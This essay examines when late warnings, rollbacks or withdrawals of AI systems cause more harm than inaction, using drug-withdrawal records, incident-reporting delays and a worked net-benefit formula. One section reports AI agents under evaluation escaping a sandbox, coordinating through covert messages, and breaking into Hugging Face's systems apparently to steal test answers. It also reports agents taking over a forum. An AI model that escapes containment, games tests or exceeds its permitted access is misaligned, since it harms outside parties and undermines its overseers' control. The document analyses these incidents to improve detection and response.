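# When delayed safety warnings about AI systems make responses worse than inaction

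## Warnings, rollbacks and withdrawals of AI systems

People often discover a fault in an AI system only once it is in use. The developer, a regulator or a customer can then respond by warning users, changing the system or withdrawing it. Every response has drawbacks, which tend to grow as people come to depend on the system. A warning can therefore arrive so late that acting on it does more harm than doing nothing. Medicine and software security have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, but the record for AI systems is short.

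A case from medicine shows how the problem can arise. In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. A common measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary of the Polish study, reports that this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% in examinations done without it in the three months afterwards. With the tool switched on, the share was 25.3%, The Hospitalist reported.

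Suppose a hospital in this position receives the figures as a warning and takes them at face value. If it switches the tool off, detection falls from 25.3% to 22.4%. If it leaves the tool on, detection stays below the 28.4% of the earlier months, and the doctors' own skill may keep declining. The hospital can't return to that earlier rate, at least until the doctors regain the lost skill.

The figures illustrate the dilemma but do not prove that these hospitals faced it. The study compared two periods, and the patients in them differed somewhat. Zhou adds that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect the result considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the fall in unassisted detection as an early signal. The gap between 25.3% and 22.4% is even less certain. With about 700 examinations in each group, the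 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −1.5 to +7.5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it.

### From advisory to withdrawal

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) introduced the toolkit for correcting an AI model after release in *Deployment corrections*, adapting it from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. They sorted the measures by what the developer restricts: who may use the model, how often, which capabilities it has, for which purposes people may use it, and whether it runs at all. Sorting the measures by how much they take away from users is more useful for examining late action.

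The mildest response is an advisory, a public or targeted notice that describes a danger and the steps to take. It doesn't change the system and helps only if its recipients can act on it. O'Brien and colleagues treat notices as an accompaniment to other measures and suggest sending them in tiers. Customers with safety-critical products, such as the makers of mental health apps, would hear first and learn what they could use instead. An email and a public announcement might be enough for individual subscribers.

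A safeguard update goes further, because it changes the system's behaviour without requiring the user to act. The developer might add a filter that blocks text resembling malware, or train the model further so that it avoids certain answers. O'Brien and colleagues note that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. After criticism of how ChatGPT handled users in distress, OpenAI changed the way it answers questions about personal challenges and added reminders to take breaks. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) includes this among its examples from news reports.

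The next option is to limit some users or some functions. A developer can cap the number of prompts per hour, cut a model off from the web, or block access from a country, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. Developers can also introduce limits gradually. Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would allow them two hours a day at first, then progressively less. Exemptions can also reduce disruption. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds that criminals and political operatives are misusing its model and brings back an hourly cap on prompts, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it had approved beforehand.

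A rollback replaces the current version of a model or program with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. For a model that only answers questions, this nearly undoes the update. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with other software, are harder to restore. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a complete recovery may need compatible memory, the right versions of tools, and sometimes a snapshot of what the agent had stored, as well as the old configuration. If the agent has already written to outside systems, someone may have to issue new transactions to cancel the old ones, and some effects cannot be repaired. The longer a faulty agent has run, the more of these effects will remain after a rollback.

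Withdrawal, the strongest response, takes the product out of use or off the market. It can be temporary, as with the suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, or it can include destroying the model. In two early cases, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that other products had hardly begun to depend on either. They expected dependence to grow as more people adopted models and used them for more sensitive tasks. A shutdown, they warned, could then break customers' applications and, in certain industries, lead to deaths.

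Developers and safety-critical customers should agree in advance on a fallback to use if an AI product is withdrawn, whether an older model, ordinary software or human staff. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) counts human staff as a fallback only if the firm still employs enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise. Many plans would fail these conditions. Even practice may not be enough, since doctors in Poland kept performing unassisted examinations after an AI tool arrived and their detection rate still seems to have fallen.

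Later work has considered a wider range of responders. Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses reported in three public databases of AI incidents, which hold 9,705 entries in all. Their categories cover developers' actions as well as court orders, regulators' fines, compensation, removal from app stores, and denial. The data record what news articles reported, not whether a measure was carried out or worked, and they miss most engineering fixes made out of public view. The study therefore shows how varied responses have become, but not whether late ones helped.

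Companies have written some measures for restricting or withdrawing AI systems into their own policies. NVIDIA's safety framework mentions reduced access, rollback and, "as a last resort", full removal from the market, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not specifying what would trigger these steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures to slow, suspend, retire and terminate hosted models, and found them only partly in place at four vendors. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was still calling for standard playbooks on when to revoke access or roll a model back. The rules for using these measures are mostly unwritten, and a company without such rules has to decide what to do during the incident.

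### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Most of these responses depend on the developer still controlling the model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers it owns or rents, and users send requests to those servers. Replacing the weights there changes the model for everyone who uses that version, including customers of other companies that have built products on it.

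An update to a hosted AI model can carry a repair, a new fault or a botched repair to the products built on it. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay drawing on research by the Future Society, a policy organisation, describes a hypothetical start-up that builds a mental health assistant on a large hosted model. After a seemingly routine update by the model's developer, the assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance, and the start-up withdraws it, although it had changed nothing itself. The essay also reports on 143 changelogs, the published notes on updates, from five large developers between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, for instance by adding capabilities, while 4.8% focused on safety and security.

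When a model's weights are downloadable, often called open weights, anyone can copy the file and run it on their own machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can no longer monitor that copy's use, limit its rate of requests, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or discontinue it. The new owner can remove the safety mechanisms and pass on the modified model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it had no comparable way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. O'Brien, Ee and Williams had excluded such models from their 2023 framework because they judged that the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

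Developers and distribution sites keep some influence over a model after its weights are released. Sites such as Hugging Face, where people download models, can delete a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers that a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. An advisory works much as it does for a hosted model. The developer can also publish a safeguard update or a rollback, but it cannot make anyone install it, and a withdrawal mainly affects people who have not yet downloaded the file. For these reasons, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the main remaining means of control with distribution platforms and the businesses that run the models, and Casper and colleagues emphasize staged release, in which a developer grants partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still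 change its plans.

### Three claims about acting late

Three claims about late warnings are easy to run together, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

Acting late is usually worse than acting early, because harm accumulates and dependence grows in the meantime. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The public did not yet rely on the model, so the decision took no existing service away. The Polish hospitals could also have held back without taking a service away before they introduced their tool. There are exceptions, because early evidence is limited and a developer who acts on every first sign of danger will sometimes act on a false alarm.

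The harm done by a delay does not show that acting late is worse than not acting at all, which is a much stronger claim. A rollback that would have prevented 90 of 100 injuries in the first week might prevent only 10 a year later, but it is still worth doing unless the rollback itself would injure more than ten people. To show that late action is worse than none, one has to compare what would happen from that point on if the developer acted with what would happen if it did not. The harm the delay has already caused does not affect that comparison, however scandalous it may be.

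Whether warning people is worse than silence is a separate question from whether acting is worse than inaction, because a developer can install a filter without announcing it, or publish a flaw it cannot repair. A warning that is mistaken, or so alarming that people abandon something they need, could have done the same damage on the first day, so that damage should not be attributed to the delay.

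### What counts as inaction

Inaction means leaving the system in use, unchanged, from the date of the decision. The comparison excludes harm done before that date because no decision can alter it. A developer that tightens a filter without announcing it has responded. A developer that leaves a model running for another month while it prepares a fix has also responded, and the comparison should treat this as a later response.

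Inaction leaves the system unchanged, but more people may adopt it, users may rely on it more heavily, and attackers may learn to exploit it. The harm may also end sooner than expected. Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would close unless a bid allowed it to continue. For anyone considering a new restriction on the service that month, inaction might have meant years of further use or only a short period.

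It is important to keep inaction as the baseline, because a response can be better than inaction and still be worse than another available response. Suppose that 100 patients will come to harm over the next year if the start-up leaves its mental health assistant in use unchanged. If it withdraws the assistant, 70 will, mostly people who lose support they had relied on. Withdrawal then harms 30 fewer patients than inaction. But suppose the start-up could instead stop the assistant from discussing medication, and that only 20 patients would come to harm if it did. Withdrawal harms 50 more patients than this milder response, so a critic could fairly say that it made things worse than they needed to be. That would show that the start-up chose the wrong response, but doing nothing would still have been wrong.

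## How long warnings take and where the time goes

People may have been coming to harm for months by the time a developer considers whether to act. Latency is the time from the first harm, or the first sign of danger, until a response takes effect. A long latency gives dependence time to grow and the danger time to spread, though it does not in itself make a response harmful. Shortening latency requires knowing where the time goes, because sending advisories faster helps little if the maker has spent a year working out what was wrong.

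### From first harm to effective response

The start-up with the mental health assistant can serve as an example, with invented dates. On 3 March the assistant agrees with a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine, and the patient falls ill (first harm). On 20 March a therapist notices that several patients are doing worse (detection). On 10 April the start-up traces the problem to an update of the underlying model (attribution). It decides on 17 April to warn its users (decision) and emails them the next day (notice). By 2 May most of them have read the email and spoken to a doctor (action by users). The latency is 60 days: 17 for detection, 21 for attribution, 7 for the decision, 1 for the notice and 14 for action by users, so instant emails would have saved only one day.

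Problems take longer to detect when nobody is monitoring for them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Adding monitors produces more alerts for staff to check. Some harms are spread so thinly that a developer can't see them in its own data and learns of them only if the people affected complain.

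Attributing harm to a product takes longest when the harm has other plausible causes. A patient who gets worse on a new drug was usually already ill, so the illness may be the cause. With AI products, the evidence is often divided between companies. A start-up that builds on another company's model hears the complaints, but only the model's developer knows what an update changed.

The decision can stall even when the cause is fairly clear. The people deciding have to weigh the chance of a false alarm, what users would lose, and what the response would cost the company, including its exposure to product liability (legal responsibility for harm caused by its products). Some of this delay is useful, because a company that waits for a second report will withdraw fewer safe products.

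A company can send a notice quickly, but it may choose to keep quiet or tell only a regulator. The time users need to act depends on the product and is longest when they have to install a repair themselves. Attackers may also read a notice about a software flaw, so users have to act within the time to exploit, the interval before an attacker first uses the flaw.

### Drug withdrawals since 1950

Medicine has the longest record of such delays. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products that makers or regulators withdrew over suspected side effects, identified from World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases. It excludes herbal and over-the-counter products and those withdrawn for purely commercial reasons. For each product, it gives the year of launch,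 the year someone first reported the reaction and the year any country first withdrew the product. The table shows the median intervals, with the range for the middle half of the products in brackets.

| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
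| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

Reports of side effects came sooner for newer drugs, but drugs with reports soon after launch still waited about as long between report and withdrawal as the others. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in time from launch to withdrawal to earlier reports. They suggest that the remaining delay persists because causes are hard to establish and regulators are inconsistent.

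The review's design exaggerates the fall from six years to three. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the data only if some country had withdrawn it by the end of the search, so the longest delays for recent drugs are missing. Even with this bias towards short intervals, the wait between report and withdrawal showed no consistent downward trend among drugs launched after 1960. More encouragingly, from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole set.

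The record gives only limited support to the defence that regulators were using the time to gather evidence. For 330 of the 462 products, the best evidence available before the year of withdrawal was still case reports, which describe individual patients and have no comparison group. More reports may have accumulated during the wait, which can justify some of it, but in most cases nobody seems to have completed a controlled study. Among products launched from 2000 onward, the share with case reports as the best evidence was lower, at 35%, but there were only 26 such products.

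The true delay was longer than the six-year median. That figure is measured from the first published report, and the reviewers had no data on how long the reaction had gone unpublished. Doctors seldom report side effects, partly because they forget, lack time or are unsure of the cause. The measurement also stops at the first withdrawal anywhere in the world. Of the products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country, and patients elsewhere may have gone on taking them.

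Drugs later withdrawn because of deaths often stayed on sale for years after the first death was reported. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs for which makers or regulators had given deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 (38%) were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and 12 (15%) in the second year. The other 38 (47%) were not withdrawn anywhere for more than two years. The average wait was 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses and 4 years when they occurred at normal doses.

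Regulators have also reached different decisions about the same drug, and better detection does not end such disagreements. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone over fatal liver damage, while the United States at first asked for closer liver monitoring.

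The 2015 review concludes that earlier action could have prevented some of the deaths, but it doesn't establish whether late action was worse than none. Two of its cases suggest that withdrawal still helped after people had died. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the inhaled drug fenoterol was withdrawn, and cases of a rare muscle and blood disorder fell after the withdrawal of L-tryptophan, a supplement linked to it. Both reviews cover only products that were eventually withdrawn, so they cannot show how often waiting prevented a mistaken withdrawal.

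### Dating AI incidents

Nobody has assembled a comparable history of withdrawals for AI. Researchers have made a narrower measurement of how long an incident takes to appear in a public database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three such databases with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. The records gave the date the harm began for 4,276 of the incidents. Where the listing date was also known, the listing came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the delays ran from 5 to 485 days.

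The 117-day figure is rough. If a record gave only a month or a year for the start, the researchers used the first day of that period, which lengthens some of the delays. The figure also measures how long it took for a database to list the harm, and the company or the victims may have known about it long before then.

The choice of date can make a company look better prepared than it was. When Allmendinger and colleagues dated every incident by when the database listed it, 106 more incidents counted as involving a type of risk the company had disclosed beforehand. In those cases, the company had disclosed the risk after the harm began but before the database listed the incident. The companies that supplied or used the systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents, so the public record depends heavily on journalists and volunteers.

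Slow reporting also makes the latest months look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not been reported yet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction from epidemiology called nowcasting. The paper takes 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, and calculates the delay between each event and its report. It discards negative delays and those of more than five years, then fits a log-normal curve to the rest. Such a curve suits data in which most delays are short and a few are extremely long.

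The curve, F(d), gives the share of incidents reported within d days. If the database holds n incidents from a period that ended d days ago, the estimated true number is n divided by F(d). The fitted values for autonomous vehicles imply that half of all reports arrive within about 17 days and about 59% within 30 days. If three incidents from a month ago are known, the estimated total is therefore about five (3 ÷ 0.59). The average delay in the data was 170 days because a few reports arrived years late. Abraham and colleagues applied the correction to the latest six months of vehicle incidents and the latest four months of deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or videos). The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

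Nowcasting can account for incidents that will be reported late, but not for those that are never reported. Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California must report collisions to the state within ten days, which provides official figures to compare with the AI Incident Database. The database's monthly counts barely tracked the official ones, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting the series by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. Unreported incidents therefore appear to be a bigger problem here than late reports.

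Official report forms could in principle supply better dates. The European Commission's form asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission has not formally defined any of these dates. The end could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Even if every company filled in the form perfectly, the three dates would show only how long detection took. An investigator would also need to know when the company identified the cause, when it chose a response and when users could act on it.

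### Deadlines for telling a regulator

Several laws now limit how long an AI company may wait to report a serious incident. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so none of them limits how long the company takes to notice it.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities |
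| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | As above, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |

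The EU's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems. The code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their own obligations under the Act.

A report under any of these rules is not a public warning. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the European bodies receiving the reports have no mandate to share them with the public, and that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure. A regulator may open an investigation, which could eventually lead to an advisory or an order. Until then, the product's users know no more than before, and the latency keeps growing even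 though the company has met its deadline.

The definitions also leave out many incidents. SB 53 covers loss of control over a frontier model (one of the most advanced) only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, the incident would not meet that condition unless someone got hurt. It might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

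### The agents that left OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a hacking test, as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, but the agents got out.

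The first signs date from May. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had begun exchanging messages through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for developers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that this traffic went undetected for months. In early July the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same program to reach the internet, and from there Hugging Face.

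Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published an account on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own (*OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, The Korea Times, 2026). The public was therefore warned about the attack five days before learning its source.

Press accounts agree that OpenAI lost about a week but differ on the stage at which it lost the time. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed, which would be a failure of detection. The headline *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) instead suggests a failure of attribution. Better sandbox alarms would help with detection, but attribution requires a way to match the attack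 a victim sees with the activity of one's own agents.

OpenAI's understanding of the cause kept changing after the announcement. The company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its running account, updated until September. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A security team can close the hole in Artifactory, but a model with this tendency may look for another one, so the second diagnosis also calls for changes to training. On 18 August, four weeks after acknowledging its role, OpenAI set out plans for both security and training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

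Counting from May, it took between seven and twelve weeks for the public to learn whose agents they were. That count relies on hindsight, as the drug reviews do when they start from the first report of a side effect. The technical report notes that messages between agents are not dangerous in themselves. A company that halted every test with odd behaviour would halt a great many. Counting from the outage in early July is fairer and gives two to three weeks. According to the report, the guardrails OpenAI uses for its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had the means to notice sooner but was not using them in its research environment.

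In a second case, the delay came at the notice stage. Collins (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German forum. eWeek's August article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also revealed such incidents, in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

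### Halting a job in 35 seconds

Stopping a model can be very fast by comparison. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new precautions. For research jobs, OpenAI now has a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The week that OpenAI reportedly lost in July is about 17,000 times as long. Had the system existed then, it would not have shortened that week, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop.

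A second precaution addresses this more directly by stopping a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI has made that decision in advance, so no one has to be woken up or persuaded. The rule covers only internet access and depends on the monitor working. It might have cut the July intrusion short, but the messages in May probably wouldn't have triggered it, because the agents exchanged them inside OpenAI's own network.

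Research jobs are also the easiest to halt because no customer relies on them. OpenAI therefore had good reason to act in July, no matter how much time it had lost. The developer of a released model could cut off the output just as quickly, but its customers might need weeks to move to a fallback.

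## Calculating when late action is worse than none

A developer that can stop a model in 35 seconds still has to work out whether stopping it would help. It can use a short formula to compare acting now with doing nothing. Most of the inputs will be rough estimates, but writing them down makes it easier to see which ones determine the answer, and harder to treat a wasted year as a reason not to act.

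### The formula

Let h(s) be the harm rate under inaction, the number of incidents expected in week s if nobody changes the system. The remaining harm is the sum of h(s) from week t, when the response takes effect, to week T, when people would have stopped using the system anyway. A response rarely prevents all of this harm, so let r be the share it prevents.

The response has costs too. Some recur every week: people lose whatever good the product did them and face the risks of the fallback. This running cost is c(s). Others come once, with the change itself, such as the surgery to replace a heart implant or the disruption of a sudden shutdown. This one-off cost is S(t), because it can depend on when the change happens. The net benefit of a response that takes effect at time t is then:

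N(t) = ∫ₜᵀ [r·h(s) − c(s)] ds − S(t)

The integral adds up the weekly balance from t to T. The response does less harm than inaction if N(t) is positive, and more if it is negative. The break-even date is the date after which N(t) is negative. Every term has to be in the same unit, such as incidents of equal seriousness. Each response has its own values of r, c and S, and so its own break-even date.

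Harm from before week t does not appear in the formula, although it may help to predict the future rate.

### When delay changes the verdict

Suppose the weekly rates, r and S all stay constant. The formula then reduces to N(t) = (r·h − c)(T − t) − S. If r·h is greater than c, each week of delay loses the same amount of benefit, and N(t) becomes negative only when the time left, T − t, falls below S ÷ (r·h − c). A withdrawal that was worthwhile a year ago is therefore still worthwhile if enough use remains. If the product always seems to have another five years of use left, delay doesn't weaken the case for acting.

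While plenty of use remains, late action can become worse than none only if something else changes. The harm rate may fall because users have learned to work around the fault, or because the most vulnerable people have already been harmed. The one-off loss from acting may rise as customers build the product into their own services, as O'Brien and colleagues expected with AI models. The ongoing loss rises if the fallback gets worse, as it would in a hospital whose doctors had lost some of their unassisted skill.

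Iodine tablets show how fast r can shrink. The thyroid gland absorbs radioactive iodine after a nuclear accident, and a tablet of ordinary iodine protects the gland by filling it first. *Preemptive iodide treatment in the event of a nuclear disaster* reports that 100 mg of potassium iodide blocked 98% of the uptake when people took it together with radioactive iodine, but only 60% when they took it three hours later. According to WHO's *Iodine thyroid blocking* (2017), the best time to take the tablet is from 24 hours before exposure to two hours after it, and taking it up to eight hours after is still reasonable. Starting more than 24 hours after exposure may do more harm than good, which would make r negative, because the tablet then keeps the radioactive iodine in the gland for longer.

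WHO rates the quality of the evidence behind its recommendation as very low, although the blocking effect is well established. WHO also allows repeated doses when exposure lasts more than a day, so a late advisory can still help people who still face exposure.

Too little remaining use is a common problem for models that must keep up with changing conditions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studies models that lose accuracy because conditions have changed since training. It scores each maintenance policy with a sum much like N(t), the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every retraining, alert and rollback. With the default settings, one full retraining cycle takes about 6,390 data points, 2,690 spent waiting for enough labelled examples and 3,700 spent trying out the new model. If conditions change again before the cycle ends, the new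 model is already out of date when it enters full service. T is then effectively the date of the next change, even if the product stays in use for years.

On 13 data streams, a policy that chooses between the three responses did not always beat simpler ones, though Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to. At low retraining costs, policies with frequent retraining did better. On four of the streams, the three-way policy beat retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing, but only within a limited range of higher costs on each stream. Its advantage over retraining at every alarm fitted the prediction about cycle length.

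Delay can also improve the result if S falls by more than the harm that occurs in the meantime. A developer that spends a week helping customers set up a fallback may prevent more harm than occurs during that week, and an administrator who holds back a software patch gives others time to find its bugs.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI product causes 40 harmful incidents a week at launch, and the rate halves every four weeks as users learn to avoid the fault. Removing the product would prevent all later incidents (r = 1) and has no running cost (c = 0). Without removal, people would keep using it indefinitely, so the remaining harm at week t is about 231 × 2^(−t/4) incidents. Abrupt removal would itself cause 60 equally serious incidents, and a gentler removal that helps users switch would cause 20. The table gives the net benefit of each kind of removal at the time it takes effect.

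| Week | Remaining harm | Net benefit of abrupt removal | Net benefit of gentler removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231 | +171 | +211 |
| 4 | 115 | +55 | +95 |
| 8 | 58 | −2 | +38 |
| 12 | 29 | −31 | +9 |
| 16 | 14 | −46 | −6 |

After week 7.8, abrupt removal causes more incidents than it prevents. At week four it is much less useful than at launch, but it still prevents 55 more incidents than it causes. By week eight the product has caused 173 incidents and public anger may be at its height, but removal would then prevent 58 incidents and cause 60.

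The gentler removal breaks even at about week 14, but harm continues while the company phases it in. If the phase-in takes two weeks and protects nobody until it is complete, the company has to start by week 12. The gentler removal causes 40 fewer one-off incidents than the abrupt one, so it is the better choice only if fewer than 40 incidents occur during the phase-in. The product causes that many in just over a week at launch, and in about two and a half weeks at week four. A company that discovers the fault early therefore has more reason to choose abrupt removal than one that discovers it late.

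These break-even dates depend on the harm fading. If it stayed at 40 incidents a week, abrupt removal would do more good than harm whenever more than a week and a half of use remained. Anyone who argues that it is too late to withdraw a product should therefore have evidence that the harm is fading or that one of the other quantities has changed.

### How sure the developer has to be

The calculation so far assumes that the danger is real. If it is a false alarm, removal prevents nothing and still causes 60 incidents (S). If the danger is real with probability p, the expected benefit of removal is p times the remaining harm, minus S. Removal is better than inaction when p is greater than S divided by the remaining harm. In the example, p must exceed 26% at launch and 52% at week four. After week 7.8, abrupt removal would do more harm than good even if the danger were certain.

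Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the usual formula for the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For removal at launch, B is 171 and H is 60, which gives 26% again.

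The threshold varies widely between illnesses. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. The company in the example is at first like a doctor treating malaria. Within two months it is more like one considering chemotherapy, although the fault and the remedy are the same.

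Evidence usually improves with time, but the probability of danger needed to justify removal also rises, here from 26% at launch to 52% four weeks later. A company that starts at exactly 26% needs evidence about three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not to reach 52%. If four weeks of investigation produce anything weaker, the company will know more than it did at launch but have less justification for removal.

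A milder response can be worthwhile even when the danger is much less likely to be real. If it prevents only a share r of the remaining harm, p has to exceed S ÷ (r × remaining harm). Suppose an advisory prevents a tenth of the incidents and causes one, because a user misunderstands it. At week four, it is worth sending if the danger is more than about 9% likely to be real. The company could send it while still investigating whether to remove the product.

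### Waiting for better evidence

Even when p is above 26%, the threshold at which immediate removal is better than doing nothing, a company may do better to wait. Suppose that p is 30% at launch. Immediate removal has an expected net benefit of 0.3 × 231 − 60, or about 9 incidents avoided. If a free test can establish within two weeks whether the danger is real, and the company removes the product only if the test confirms it, the expected net benefit is 0.3 × (163 − 60), or about 31. The availability of such a test raises the threshold for immediate removal from 26% to 47%.

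Waiting helps here because the company can't undo the harm that removal causes. Economists have studied this situation since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry published related work. The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that a government can clear for farming now or later. If the government waits, clearing the forest later yields 140 units, while preserving it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in either case, but clearing the forest now removes that choice. Quasi-option value is the value of what the government learns by waiting.

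*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes quasi-option value from a measure that Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment. In the two-week test, the quasi-option value is 31 incidents, because a company that waited without learning anything would not act at all. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 22 incidents, the amount by which waiting beats immediate removal, and it leads to the same decision.

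Unlike the forest, a faulty product may do damage while the company waits. The OECD chapter discusses this complication for global warming, where the costs of acting and the warming during the delay may both be irreversible. In the product example, about 68 people are harmed during the two-week test if the danger is real. If the test took six weeks, the expected benefit of waiting would fall to about 6 incidents, and the company should remove the product at once.

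*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) calls this loss the cost of delay. It compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical, one that takes a year and a more accurate one that takes five. In a scenario with a fatal illness and little prior knowledge of the chemical's toxicity, the slower test has a negative value for a regulator that weighs costs against benefits, because people stay exposed for too long while the regulator waits. The slower test becomes worthwhile when the regulator knows more about the toxicity at the start. Neither test can have a negative value for a regulator that would not act without further evidence, because waiting for the results does not postpone any action.

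A long wait can still be worth it. In a worked example in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, two more years of research on a new drug save 435.5 years of good health by reducing the risk of a wrong decision, while the delay loses 127.4, for a net gain of 308.1. The research in that example informs ten years of later decisions, which is longer than research on most AI products could.

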